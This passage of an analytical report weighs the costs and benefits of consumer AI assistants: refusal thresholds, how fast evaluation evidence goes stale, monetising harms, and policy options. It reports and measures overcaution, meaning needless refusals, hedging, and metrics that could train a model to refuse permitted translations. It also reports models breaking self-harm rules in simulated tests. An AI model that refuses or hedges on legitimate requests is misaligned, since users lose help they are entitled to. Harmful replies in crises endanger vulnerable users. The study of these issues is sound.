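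Partial answers also make missing help harder to count. When the researchers asked GPT-5 the firework question, it withheld the numbers, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist. Under the scoring rules, useful alternatives like these can earn three points out of four, even though a licensed display operator who needed the numbers still doesn't have them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method for producing more constructive replies, which keeps the refusal but adds explanations and safer alternatives.

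### When an assistant should answer

A partial answer can help when the full one would be dangerous. When the assistant simply isn't sure, it has to decide whether to risk being wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule for this decision. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen threshold between 0 and 1. If the assistant's chance of being right is *c*, answering beats abstaining when its expected score is above zero:

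$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

$$c(1-t) > (1-c)\,t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c > t$$

With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, apparently by mistake.) If an assistant is 80% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain.

Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models in effect set *t* to zero, because a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so training a model to do well on such tests teaches it to guess.

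Outside a test, *t* should depend on what is at stake and on what the user will do if the assistant abstains. Let *R* be the value of acting on a right answer, *W* the value of acting on a wrong one, and *A* the value of whatever the user does without an answer. Answering is better when *cR* + (1 − *c*)*W* is greater than *A*, which gives

$$t = \frac{A - W}{R - W}$$

In this invented example, a right answer is worth $10, but $6 to a user who spends time looking it up.

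| Loss from a wrong answer | *t* if the user would do nothing | *t* if the user would look it up | *t* if the user would guess and be right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 17% | 67% | 50% |
| $30 | 75% | 90% | 50% |
| $990 | 99% | 99.6% | 50% |

Higher stakes raise the threshold for answering in the first two cases but not in the last. If the user is going to act on a guess anyway, the assistant should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than they are, however much is at stake. A threshold set high to protect users who can phone a nurse could therefore deny useful answers to users who have no one to ask.

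The assistant rarely knows which of these people it is talking to. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harm, and suggest stating *t* in each test question instead. But people hardly ever state a threshold when they ask about antibiotics. Instead of simply answering or abstaining, an assistant can also give its best guess, say how sure it is and suggest where to check.

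*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, tended to abstain only when its measured confidence fell below about 39%. That is the right policy if a wrong answer does about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good, but for many questions about money or health, a wrong answer does relatively more harm than that. Even when told a threshold, the model didn't apply it perfectly. It gave its own confidence too little weight relative to the threshold, which made it somewhat too cautious.

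### Fewer wrong answers, more missing ones

Raising the confidence threshold for answering reduces confabulation without adding to the model's knowledge. Suppose an assistant gets 100 questions. It is 95% confident in its answers to 60 of them, 70% confident on 20 and 30% confident on 20, and these levels match how often it is right.

| The assistant answers if it is | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Score if a wrong answer costs 3 |
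|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At all able to guess | 77 | 23 | 0 | 54 | 8 |
| More than 50% sure | 71 | 9 | 20 | 62 | 44 |
| More than 75% sure | 57 | 3 | 40 | 54 | 48 |

The first row has the most right answers, and the last has the fewest wrong ones. Moving from the middle row to the last prevents six wrong answers but loses 14 right ones. This is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, but not if it is 1.

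A model can sometimes abstain much more often while losing few right answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. It therefore gave 2 percentage points fewer right answers and 49 points fewer wrong ones. This makes it the better model on net unless the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 4% of the benefit from a right one (0.02 ÷ 0.49).

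Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it has to answer from memory, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Whether users are better off depends on *t*.

One-sided measures are still common. An assistant that declined every question would have a 0% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. It would also get a perfect score on OpenAI's main metric for disallowed content, the share of replies that aren't unsafe. On that metric, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow. Training the model to raise that score could have made it refuse legitimate translations.

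Of the four models in Anthropic's results, Sonnet 5 on claude.ai helped with the fewest harmful requests but refused the most benign ones. Ranking the models on only one of these measures would put it either first or last.

### What a cost estimate would need

For outright refusals, the cost is

$$\text{cost} = N \times f \times (V - A)$$

where *N* is the number of reasonable requests on sensitive topics, *f* is the share of them that the assistant refuses, *V* is the average value of a good answer, and *A* is the average value of what refused users get instead. If they rephrase the request and it works, the cost is a minute of their time. If they turn to a forum and follow bad advice, *A* is negative and the cost is more than the whole value of the answer.

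Published figures exist only for *f*, and they come from tests on developers' own prompts. If 1% of ChatGPT's roughly 3 billion daily messages were reasonable requests on sensitive topics, and ChatGPT refused 0.47% of them, as Opus 5 does on claude.ai, it would needlessly refuse about 140,000 requests a day. If the share were 10% and the refusal rate were Sonnet 5's 1.54%, it would needlessly refuse about 4.6 million a day. Both shares are guesses, and ChatGPT may not refuse as often as Claude.

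Even the higher count is far below the middle estimate of 63 million faulty answers a day. For outright refusals to do as much harm as faulty answers, the average refusal would have to be about 14 times as harmful as the average faulty answer. This is possible if a few refusals leave people in danger, but it seems unlikely for refusals in general. The count leaves out hedging, abstention and blocks by classifiers, which together could easily be more common than outright refusals.

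Companies could fill some of these gaps with data they already hold. OpenAI uses its rewritten replies from past conversations to forecast both disallowed content and fabricated facts. For example, it predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would raise the rate of disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07%. These replies could also show how often a model needlessly refuses or hedges, if experts checked a sample. Records of who retries on a weaker model after a block would show how many people recover most of the help.

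To estimate *V* − *A*, researchers would have to contact people after a refusal and find out what they did next. Better still, a company could choose low-risk topics where its assistant is too cautious, randomly give some users fuller answers, and compare how both groups' problems turned out a few weeks later. Companies couldn't ethically do this for requests that might help someone build a weapon, so they could only guess how much users lose from caution on those topics. Companies would also have to survey people who had stopped using the assistant, or they would miss anyone who left after being refused.

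## How quickly evidence about assistants goes out of date

Some findings about assistants are much more likely than others to go out of date when a company replaces its model. A company might well do so before a study like this is finished or soon after it appears, and the same is true for most research on assistants. If the new model behaves differently in ways that matter, the study no longer describes what people use.

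### Which model a study measures

Some studies don't depend on a single model. The survey behind the $172 billion estimate covered every AI tool people used. Zhao and colleagues' two-week trial ran from May to July 2026, and OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, in May and June. Their result therefore describes ChatGPT as a changing product, which is also how people experience it.

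The results of testing an assistant's replies depend on the model, but studies often don't make clear which model they tested. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* reviewed 137 studies and found that 99.3% tested closed models, whose inner workings outsiders can't inspect, and gave too little information to identify them.

Different users of the same product get different models, so the product's name doesn't identify the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, while GPT-6 is becoming the default for paying users. Someone on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro drops to a version of GPT-5.6. A study of the best model in ChatGPT may therefore be weak evidence about the one most people use.

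### How soon the model changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of models' capability. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each.

The seven-week figure exaggerates the turnover that consumers see. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and few consumers may use the leading model. How long a model stays in ChatGPT is more relevant. GPT-5.1 arrived on 12 November 2025 (MacRumors, *OpenAI Launches Smarter, More Conversational ChatGPT 5.1*, 2025) and left four months later (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). GPT-5 lasted about six months and GPT-4o about 21 months.

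Research often takes longer than that to be published. The table gives limits on the time between the end of data collection and publication for six studies. Where only the year of publication is given, the limit is based on the earliest or latest possible date in that year.

| Study | Data collected | Appeared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, errors in replies | April–August 2023 | 2025 | at least 16 months |
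| Daepp and Slaughter, use of Bing Copilot | April–September 2024 | 2026 | at least 15 months |
| Bean and colleagues, medical advice | autumn 2024 | 2026 | at least 13 months |
| Contractor and Reyes, learning | spring 2025 | March 2026 (draft) | about 10 months |
| EBU and BBC, answers about news | May–June 2025 | 2025 | at most 6 months |
| Zhao and colleagues, stopping AI use | May–July 2026 | 2026 | at most 5 months |

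Contractor and Reyes's students mostly used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT a month before that draft.

In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) reviewed 40 papers and reports from the year to July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each was 281 days at publication. It was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. In 35 of the 40, at least one of the models already had a successor. Iacono chose the papers for variety, so these figures don't describe the whole field, and coded them alone with help from GPT-5.6.

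*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched far more widely and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Where the comparison was possible, the median paper's models scored 10.45 points lower on Epoch AI's index than the best model available at the time of testing. That is nearly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out eight and a half months apart. But most papers don't say when testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of the dates. Among the 746 scored papers that did give a date, the gap was 3.52 points. The estimated dates may explain some of the difference, but researchers who report dates may also choose newer models.

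The best available model is also the wrong comparison for many questions about consumers. Gringras and Salahshoor themselves warn that "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." A paper that tests a cheaper model may look outdated by this measure but still describe what free users get.

Trends in the lag also need careful interpretation. If researchers kept testing the same model, the lag would grow by a year every year. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) therefore measures how much of this growth researchers offset by moving to newer models, on a scale from 0 (they never switch) to 1 (the lag stays constant). If the lag grew by three months a year, the value would be 0.75.

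### Different behaviour under the same name

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) promised more reliable facts and more focused answers. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and ChatGPT Work still used the July version, so two researchers who tested "GPT-5.6 Sol" that week could have tested different models.

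The system card for the update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports that the August version of Sol had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model Sol replaced. This comparison doesn't show how much Sol itself changed between July and August.

The same card does show this for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI tested the original version and its two updates in long simulated conversations about self-harm, in which another model played the user and tried to draw out bad replies. The original broke OpenAI's rules in 16.1% of its messages, the May update in 14.8% and the June update in 3.3%. By the end of June, a study of the original would have overstated this fault almost fivefold. (The conversations are deliberately difficult, so none of these rates applies to ordinary use.)

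Companies can also change a model's behaviour through its settings. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on each question at some settings. It accidentally reduced the time for the "Extended" setting too, and restored it on 4 February. Researchers who chose "Extended" during those weeks got less thinking time than the same setting had given in December, and probably didn't know.

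### A newer model can be worse

A new model can be less safe than the one it replaces, so old studies don't necessarily overstate harm. In the simulated self-harm conversations, the August version of Sol broke the rules in 9.9% of its messages, three times the rate of the previous model. The increase was statistically significant, although OpenAI didn't see one in its online tests of the new model. Sol also did significantly worse on gore and on disallowed sexual content, for which OpenAI added a separate filter, but it scored much higher on tests of health advice.

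A study's age therefore doesn't show whether its result is now too high or too low. OpenAI has reported improvements on factual errors over several releases, so an old error rate is probably too high. For flattery or the handling of distress, an old result could be off in either direction. GPT-4o, for example, became more flattering after its April 2025 update. Someone using an old result on these faults should widen the range of plausible values without assuming that the true value has fallen.

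### Findings that last longer

Iacono suggests judging whether each claim is out of date, rather than each paper as a whole. He expects accuracy scores and refusal rates to go out of date quickly, and findings about trust, learning and institutions to last longer. Nobody has tested this proposal, but it fits much of the evidence on assistants.

Error rates go out of date fastest. OpenAI reported a 52.5% drop in false claims on difficult questions for GPT-5.5 Instant. Together with the improvement of about 60% in August, this would mean roughly 80% fewer false claims in about five months (1 − 0.475 × 0.4), if the two tests are comparable.

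A comparison between two designs can stay accurate longer than a measurement of either one, because a better model may improve both. Suppose an assistant that lets patients lead the conversation gives wrong advice to 30 in 100, and one that interviews them gives wrong advice to 20. If a new model halves both numbers, interviewing still prevents a third of the errors. But it now spares five people in 100 instead of ten, so the original difference in percentage points is out of date.

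The evidence on tutoring gives some support for this, since steering students towards learning helped in four of six experiments, which used several tools. The contrast between designs could still disappear if companies made the better one standard, because the worse one would no longer be in use.

People's habits don't change as soon as a company releases a new model. Many participants in the Oxford medical trial left out symptoms the assistant needed, and people will probably keep doing this, though it will matter less if assistants ask about them. Trust may also change more slowly than quality. A student who caught an assistant inventing references in 2023 might still spend time checking every one today, even if many of the errors are gone. Someone who learned to trust a good version might keep trusting a worse one.

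What assistants replace probably changes slowly too, because it depends on factors such as people's friendships and their distance from a clinic. The spread of AI summaries in search results is an exception. Findings about people can also go out of date quickly. In the Stanford survey, the median payment people wanted for giving up AI more than tripled in eight months.

### Repeating studies and keeping old models

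The simplest remedy is to repeat the same study every few months. Only three of Iacono's 40 papers had clearly rerun any of their tests on a newer model. Even then, results from different rounds may not be comparable, because the questions, the graders and the websites that assistants search can change. OpenAI warns that, for similar reasons, scores from its earlier system cards generally aren't comparable with new ones, and it reports new scores for older models alongside those for the latest.

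Suppose one year's test finds faults in 40% of an assistant's answers, and the next year's test finds faults in 25% of its successor's. If the newer test finds faults in 33% of the old model's answers, only eight points of the 15-point drop come from the new model, and the other seven come from changes in the test.

This check is possible only if the old model still exists. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examines 5,242 papers and counts a paper as rapidly outdated if the model it used was retired within two years of publication. Models whose weights anyone can download don't have this problem, but most consumers use closed ones.

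When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it did not immediately change developers' access to the model. This only partly helps researchers, because a model reached that way lacks ChatGPT's instructions, memory and filters. Companies might also have good reasons not to bring back some versions. The flattering GPT-4o update, for example, would be useful for studying delusions, but giving it to approved researchers would be safer than releasing it to the public.

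Researchers also need to record exactly what they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of full papers gave the date of testing, and 21.2% of those on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on. They propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. A checklist can't reveal changes that a company doesn't announce, but the date of each conversation would at least let readers match results to later disclosures. With the "Extended" setting, readers could have identified the affected tests from the date, but not from the model's name and setting.

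### Trials and reviews that expect change

Researchers could build a model change into a long trial by randomly assigning people to no assistant, an assistant that stays the same, or one that switches to a new model halfway through. Comparing the two assistant groups after the switch would show whether the new model changes the outcome, and comparing each with the group without an assistant would show whether either model helps.

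Such a trial would have to be large. If a new model halved the effect on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found, the two assistant groups would differ by 0.05 standard deviations. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 6,300 people per group, compared with just over 300 in theirs. People would also bring habits from the old model to the new one, so the new model's full effect might not appear in the first weeks after the switch.

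Continuously updated reviews add new studies as they appear, which avoids relying on one trial, but they can combine results from model versions that should be kept separate. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) raises this objection to a review of language models in mental health care. The name "GPT-4" referred to several versions, and the model's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. *Authors’ Reply* (Johnson, Leung and Chan, 2026) responds that the treatments combined in health reviews are rarely identical, and that the review recorded model versions and test dates.

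Some variety among the studies in a review is normal. A steady trend is a bigger problem, because the average then describes a model from the middle of the period. If error rates were 40%, 30% and 20% in three successive years, the average would be 30%, but the latest model's rate would be 20%. Reviewers who have the dates can show the trend as well as the average. Even so, a review that accepts only journal articles will often describe models that are more than a year old.

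### Quick tests with simulated users

Simulated conversations are much faster to run than trials. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, used them to test ten models on 809 kinds of behaviour, such as encouraging users to think for themselves. For each behaviour, a language model played a teenager or an adult in six scenarios and pushed the tested model towards failure. Another model judged the resulting 48,540 conversations.

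The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour only 16.3% of the time. They often failed by doing the student's thinking. Because the tests put the models under pressure, these figures don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in normal use.

The automated judge agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. But MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that the experts covered only 18 of the 809 behaviours and their agreement with one another varied widely. Simulated users are another weakness, since the simulated patients in the Oxford medical trial were a poor guide to real ones.

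A more basic problem is that good behaviour may not lead to good outcomes. ImpactBench counts a model's diagnosis as harmful if no clinician oversees it. That makes sense for someone who can see a doctor tomorrow, but a fairly accurate diagnosis might help someone who can't see one at all. A model could therefore score worse while doing more good. MIT Media Lab acknowledges that the scores don't directly measure effects on users, and calls linking them to real outcomes an essential next step.

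To establish that link, researchers could randomly assign students to models with different ImpactBench scores for learning, then test the students without AI. If students who used the higher-scoring models did better, the benchmark could give an early indication of how a new model would affect learning. Researchers would have to repeat the trial from time to time, because developers might train models to score well on the benchmark without making them better for students.

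## Adding benefits and harms together

Even a complete, up-to-date set of studies would measure the effects of assistants in hours, test scores, points on a loneliness scale, missed emergencies and deaths. To tell whether the overall effect is a gain or a loss, someone has to convert these into one unit. The main candidates are money, healthy life years and reported wellbeing, and the choice of unit can change whether the total is a gain or a loss.

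### Money, healthy years or wellbeing

| Unit | What one unit means | What it leaves out or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Money | One dollar that a person would accept to give something up | Errors people haven't noticed; the needs of people with little money |
| Healthy life years | One person living for one year in full health | Saved time, learning, convenience |
| Reported wellbeing | One person rating their satisfaction with life one point higher, from 0 to 10, for a year | Gains that don't change how people feel |

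Money works best as a common unit for everyday help, since people can put a price on a translated letter or a free evening. But a cleaner might accept $10 to give up an evening and a surgeon $100, so the surgeon's evening would count ten times as much in the total.

Healthy life years avoid this problem because a year of the cleaner's life counts the same as a year of the surgeon's. A year with a serious illness might count as 0.6 of a healthy year. This unit works well for harms like missed medical emergencies, but it gives no value to benefits like a better cover letter.

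Reported wellbeing can measure the effects of both illness and loneliness, but to include deaths, researchers have to decide which score is as bad as being dead. This measure also misses the benefit to a shopkeeper who gets her supplier letters right with ChatGPT's help but feels no happier.

Assistants are worth an estimated $172 billion a year to American users, but their effect on reported wellbeing looks close to zero and might be negative. People who stopped using them for two weeks became slightly less lonely and no less happy.

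A small change in life satisfaction could greatly change the total. The $172 billion surplus is about $1,500 per user per year. If a government valued one point of life satisfaction for a year at $15,000 (an assumed figure), a loss of 0.1 points per user would cancel the surplus. If scores have a standard deviation of two points, that loss is only 0.05 standard deviations. The existing trials of stopping or starting AI use are too small to rule out a loss of this size, or an equal gain, which would double the total.

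### Counting each effect once

Willingness to accept (WTA), the payment a user would require to give up AI tools, already combines many effects, so adding hours saved or good advice to it would count them twice.

| Effect | Already in the user's WTA? | What to add or subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved, as the user judges it | Yes | Nothing |
| Errors the user caught, and time spent checking | Yes | Nothing |
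| Errors the user believed | No, and they may have raised the WTA | The loss, plus any value the user wrongly gave the answer |
| Pleasure at being flattered | Yes | Nothing for the pleasure; any harm the user hasn't connected with it |
| Extra output that an employer keeps | Mostly no | The employer's gain |
| Harm to somebody else | No | The whole loss |

Suppose a user thinks an assistant's tax tip saved her $50, so she would want $50 more to give up the assistant. The tip was wrong, and she will later pay a $200 penalty. The total should be reduced by $250, because it includes the $50 she didn't save and leaves out the $200 penalty.

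In symbols, if *W* is what user *i* thinks the assistant is worth, *V* is what it is really worth to them, and *X* is the net effect on everybody else, then

$$\text{total} = \sum_i W_i + \sum_i (V_i - W_i) + X$$

Surveys estimate the first term. The second term corrects users' mistakes, whether they overestimate or underestimate an assistant's value. Users can underestimate it by overlooking benefits, such as a habit of checking sources that they picked up from a careful assistant.

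Analysts can double count harms too. If an assistant invents a fact about a drug and agrees with a user's wish to stop taking it, and the user ends up in hospital, the same illness could be counted under confabulation, sycophancy and health. The totals also have to cover the same people. Subtracting the illustrative $19 billion for ChatGPT's faulty answers from the $172 billion would be wrong, because the first covers users worldwide and the second covers only Americans aged 18 to 64.

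### How many deaths would cancel the surplus?

A break-even calculation avoids having to know the harm. It asks how large the harm would have to be to cancel the benefit.

To express deaths in money, American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives that figure, in 2025 prices. So

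$$\text{break-even deaths per year} = \frac{\text{yearly consumer surplus}}{\text{value of a statistical life}}$$

Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate a total surplus of $172.3 billion from the mean WTA. Dividing this by $14.2 million per death gives a break-even of about 12,100 deaths a year. If every user valued AI only as much as the median user does, the surplus would be $15.9 billion and the break-even about 1,120 deaths. With 115 million users, the first break-even is roughly ten deaths per 100,000 users a year, and the second is roughly one.

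The value of a statistical life is uncertain too. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* set it at $9.1 million and told analysts to also test $5.2 million and $12.9 million. Scaled in proportion to today's value, that range would be $8.1 million to $20.1 million. The table combines this range with the survey totals, including those that use a different limit on the highest valuation counted.

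| Yearly surplus | Deaths at $8.1m each | Deaths at $14.2m each | Deaths at $20.1m each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15.9 billion (median) | 1,960 | 1,120 | 790 |
| $89 billion (mean, counted up to $200) | 11,000 | 6,300 | 4,400 |
| $172.3 billion (mean, counted up to $500) | 21,200 | 12,100 | 8,600 |
| $280 billion (mean, counted up to $1,000) | 34,500 | 19,700 | 13,900 |

The highest break-even is more than 40 times the lowest, although every cell describes the same assistants and the same users. The calculation therefore shows which assumptions the answer is sensitive to, but not whether assistants do more good than harm, because nobody knows how many deaths they cause or prevent. The figure to compare with the table is deaths caused minus deaths prevented, which leaves out all nonfatal harms.

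The division also mixes a surplus based on WTA with a value of a statistical life based on willingness to pay. WTA tends to give larger numbers, so the break-even is probably somewhat too high.

At roughly the American suicide rate of 15 per 100,000 people a year, about 17,300 users would die by suicide each year without assistants. Assistants would have to raise that number by 70% to cancel the mean-based surplus, and such a rise would be hard to miss in national statistics. A change of about 6% would be easy to miss, but a rise of that size would cancel the median-based surplus and a fall would double it.

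### Effects on other people

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say theirs is "not a full welfare analysis", partly because it omits externalities, the effects on people other than the user. Some of these effects are good. A doctor may get through an appointment faster if the patient arrives with a clear list of symptoms, and everyone gains if assistants speed up scientific discovery.

Others are losses that no user has a reason to notice. When a programmer asks an assistant why her code fails, only she sees the answer. If she had asked on a public site like Stack Overflow, later visitors could have read it. Suppose the assistant saves each asker $1 worth of time, and a public answer would have been worth 5 cents to each of 200 later readers, or $10 in total. If more than one in ten of the questions would otherwise have gone to the public site, the readers lose more than the askers gain.

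Those readers can ask an assistant too, so their real loss may be smaller. But assistants learned many of their answers from public sites, and if fewer people post there, future models will have less to learn from. Research on social media has a similar difficulty. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) describes social media as complex systems because people influence one another, so the effect on society can differ from the sum of the effects on individuals.

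A WTA survey can even count harm to others as a benefit. If someone values an assistant highly because they use it to make fake sexual images of a classmate, their answer raises the total, and the survey leaves out the harm to the classmate.

Generating the electricity that assistants use also causes pollution. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that American data centres caused $6.7 billion in public health costs in 2023, and a projection of $20 billion for 2028. The 2028 figure is larger than the entire median-based surplus. However, data centres also run video streaming, online banking and company software, and it is unclear what share of the costs comes from consumer assistants. If it were a tenth, their 2028 cost would be $2 billion, about 1% of the mean-based surplus.

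The paper's energy figures need some care because it states that data centres increased American energy consumption ninefold in 2024, which can't be true of the country's total consumption.

### Who gains and who pays

A positive total can still leave many people worse off. By the survey's figures, about 91 million Americans aged 18 to 64 don't use generative AI. They get none of the $172 billion benefit but are still exposed to any added air pollution and higher electricity prices.

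Ghosh and colleagues report that data centres have raised electricity bills by $16 to $18 a month in low-income parts of Ohio and western Maryland. A household there with one median user would gain $11.48 a month from AI but pay at least $16 more for electricity, though some of that increase comes from other uses of data centres. They also cite a study of 86 countries in which the top 40% of earners gained from AI investment and adoption, while everyone else's share of income fell. That study covers AI in general, not only consumer assistants, and people whose share of income falls don't become poorer if total income grows enough.

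Among users, the benefits don't seem to go mainly to the rich. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that how much people value AI is only weakly related to income and not clearly related to having a degree or living in a city. Men's median valuation is about $9 a month higher than women's, and older users value AI more than younger ones, after the researchers adjust for other differences.

Economists can build a concern for poorer people into a sum by giving each person's dollars a weight:

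$$\text{weight} = \left( \frac{\text{reference income}}{\text{person's income}} \right)^{\eta}$$

If η is 0, every dollar counts the same. If it is 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the income. Suppose a user who earns $100,000 gains $40 a month from an assistant, and a neighbour who earns $25,000 pays $16 a month more for electricity. If η is 0, the total is a gain of $24. If η is 1, the neighbour's loss counts four times as much, or $64, and the total is a loss of $24. Surveys and experiments can inform the choice of η, but people who agree on the facts may still disagree about how much priority the poor should get.

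### Rare harms with an unknown rate

A very large loss can dominate a sum even if it is rare. If assistants cause one extra death per ten million American users each year, the cost is about $160 million at the official value. If they cause one per 100,000, it is about $16 billion, enough to cancel the median-based surplus. Current evidence on severe harm doesn't distinguish between these rates.

Known cases can't narrow the range much. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits as of November 2025, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report to Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). But families can sue only if they find the chats, and a lawsuit doesn't establish that the person would otherwise have lived. Lawsuits also leave out benefits, such as when an assistant persuades someone to go to hospital.

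A study that finds no cases is also weak reassurance. By a standard rule of thumb, if researchers follow *n* people and see no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of one death per 100,000 users a year, they would need to follow about 300,000 people for a year and see no such deaths. In practice they would need many more, because some people die every year for other reasons.

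Many people would also object to the arithmetic itself. At the official value, one death counts the same as about 103,000 median users losing AI for a year. That may be reasonable for a small risk spread evenly across people who know about it, such as the risk of driving. It is harder to accept if the deaths are concentrated among a few people already in crisis, while others get the benefits.

### The case for an explicit sum

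Some people conclude from these difficulties that nobody should try to add benefits and harms together. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis reply that everyone who allows, restricts or redesigns an assistant already does. Such decisions accept some harms in return for some benefits, they argue, which implies a rate of exchange between the two. If lawmakers reject a safeguard that would cost users $100 million a year and prevent 20 deaths, they are acting as if preventing a death were worth less than $5 million, whether or not they have thought about it. Supporters also argue that people make better decisions when they write the rate down, because others can then check it.

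The third premise is the weakest, as a recent American dispute over air pollution shows. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its pollution limits (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). The agency argued that its dollar figures had implied more certainty than the evidence justified.

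Precise-looking figures can mislead, and good decisions don't always need them. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set limits without weighing industry's costs against a dollar value for health. Studies have nevertheless credited the Act with very large health benefits.

But putting a price on only one side of the sum creates a different problem. The EPA still counts what its rules cost companies, but doesn't put a price on the health benefits. *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life* (Lubin) quotes critics who say this amounts to valuing life at zero, when the agency had previously used about $11.7 million. The EPA denies this and says that not pricing health doesn't mean ignoring it.

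For assistants, the benefit to users has a widely quoted dollar total, while most of the harms have no credible total, so readers who see only the available numbers will tend to treat the harms as zero. An explicit sum would strengthen that tendency unless it showed its ranges and listed the effects that have no estimate.

### The case for acting before anyone has a sum

The report to Virginia's commission argues for legislation now, although it acknowledges that there is little evidence that chatbot design has caused population-wide harm. Its argument has roughly four premises. Some users have suffered extreme harm, including delusions and suicide. Good evidence on the whole population will take years, partly because companies hold the data. Companies' voluntary safeguards haven't been enough. Lawmakers can require measures now that will do more good than harm.

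The argument draws on experience with social media, where researchers still disagree about the overall effect on young people's mental health after years of study. *Harmful effects of digital tech*, from St John's College, Cambridge, describes a paper in which Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias call this a "failing cycle" in which research moves too slowly to hold companies to account. They propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence". The University of Cambridge explains that less evidence would be needed to start testing a remedy if the company obstructs independent research and hides its own safety tests. This would also remove a company's incentive to limit the evidence.

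Lawmakers can judge a single safeguard without knowing the total value of assistants. Suppose a rule causes each of the 115 million American users annoyance worth $1 a year. At the official value of a statistical life, the rule is worthwhile if it prevents more than eight deaths a year. Whether it does is far easier to answer than whether assistants cause more than 12,100 deaths a year.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because a rule may prevent no deaths, or cause some. Mansfield et al. (2025) warn that governments have already based health policy on inconsistent or non-causal evidence about online harms. The World Happiness Report (2026) argues that balancing a policy's benefits and side effects requires a careful synthesis of research. One option offered to Virginia's lawmakers is a default chatbot without "emulated empathy". In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, a warm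 companion reduced loneliness more than a formal assistant did over 15 minutes, so this rule could take some comfort away from the people it is meant to protect.

The report also treats companion apps and general assistants as one policy problem, because people use both for company. Yet it cites a test of simulated teenage health crises in which general assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion apps only 22.2%. The same rule could prevent much less harm in general assistants than in companion apps.

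This objection is much weaker against some of the report's other proposals. Requiring companies to report serious incidents would hardly burden users and would help supply the missing evidence. Reviewing the results of a new law after a year, which the report also suggests, would do the same. Mandatory break reminders every two hours need more justification, since they interrupt everyone and nobody has shown that they help people in crisis.

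### The case for comparing designs

Ghosh and colleagues argue that people who ask whether chatbots are good or bad overall take the current product for granted. Their premises are that the chat format itself causes many of the harms, that other designs could provide much of the benefit, and that companies and governments are free to choose those designs. A chatbot usually gives one fluent answer, which hides disagreement and discourages checking. A search page shows several sources, and a spreadsheet shows the formula behind each result.

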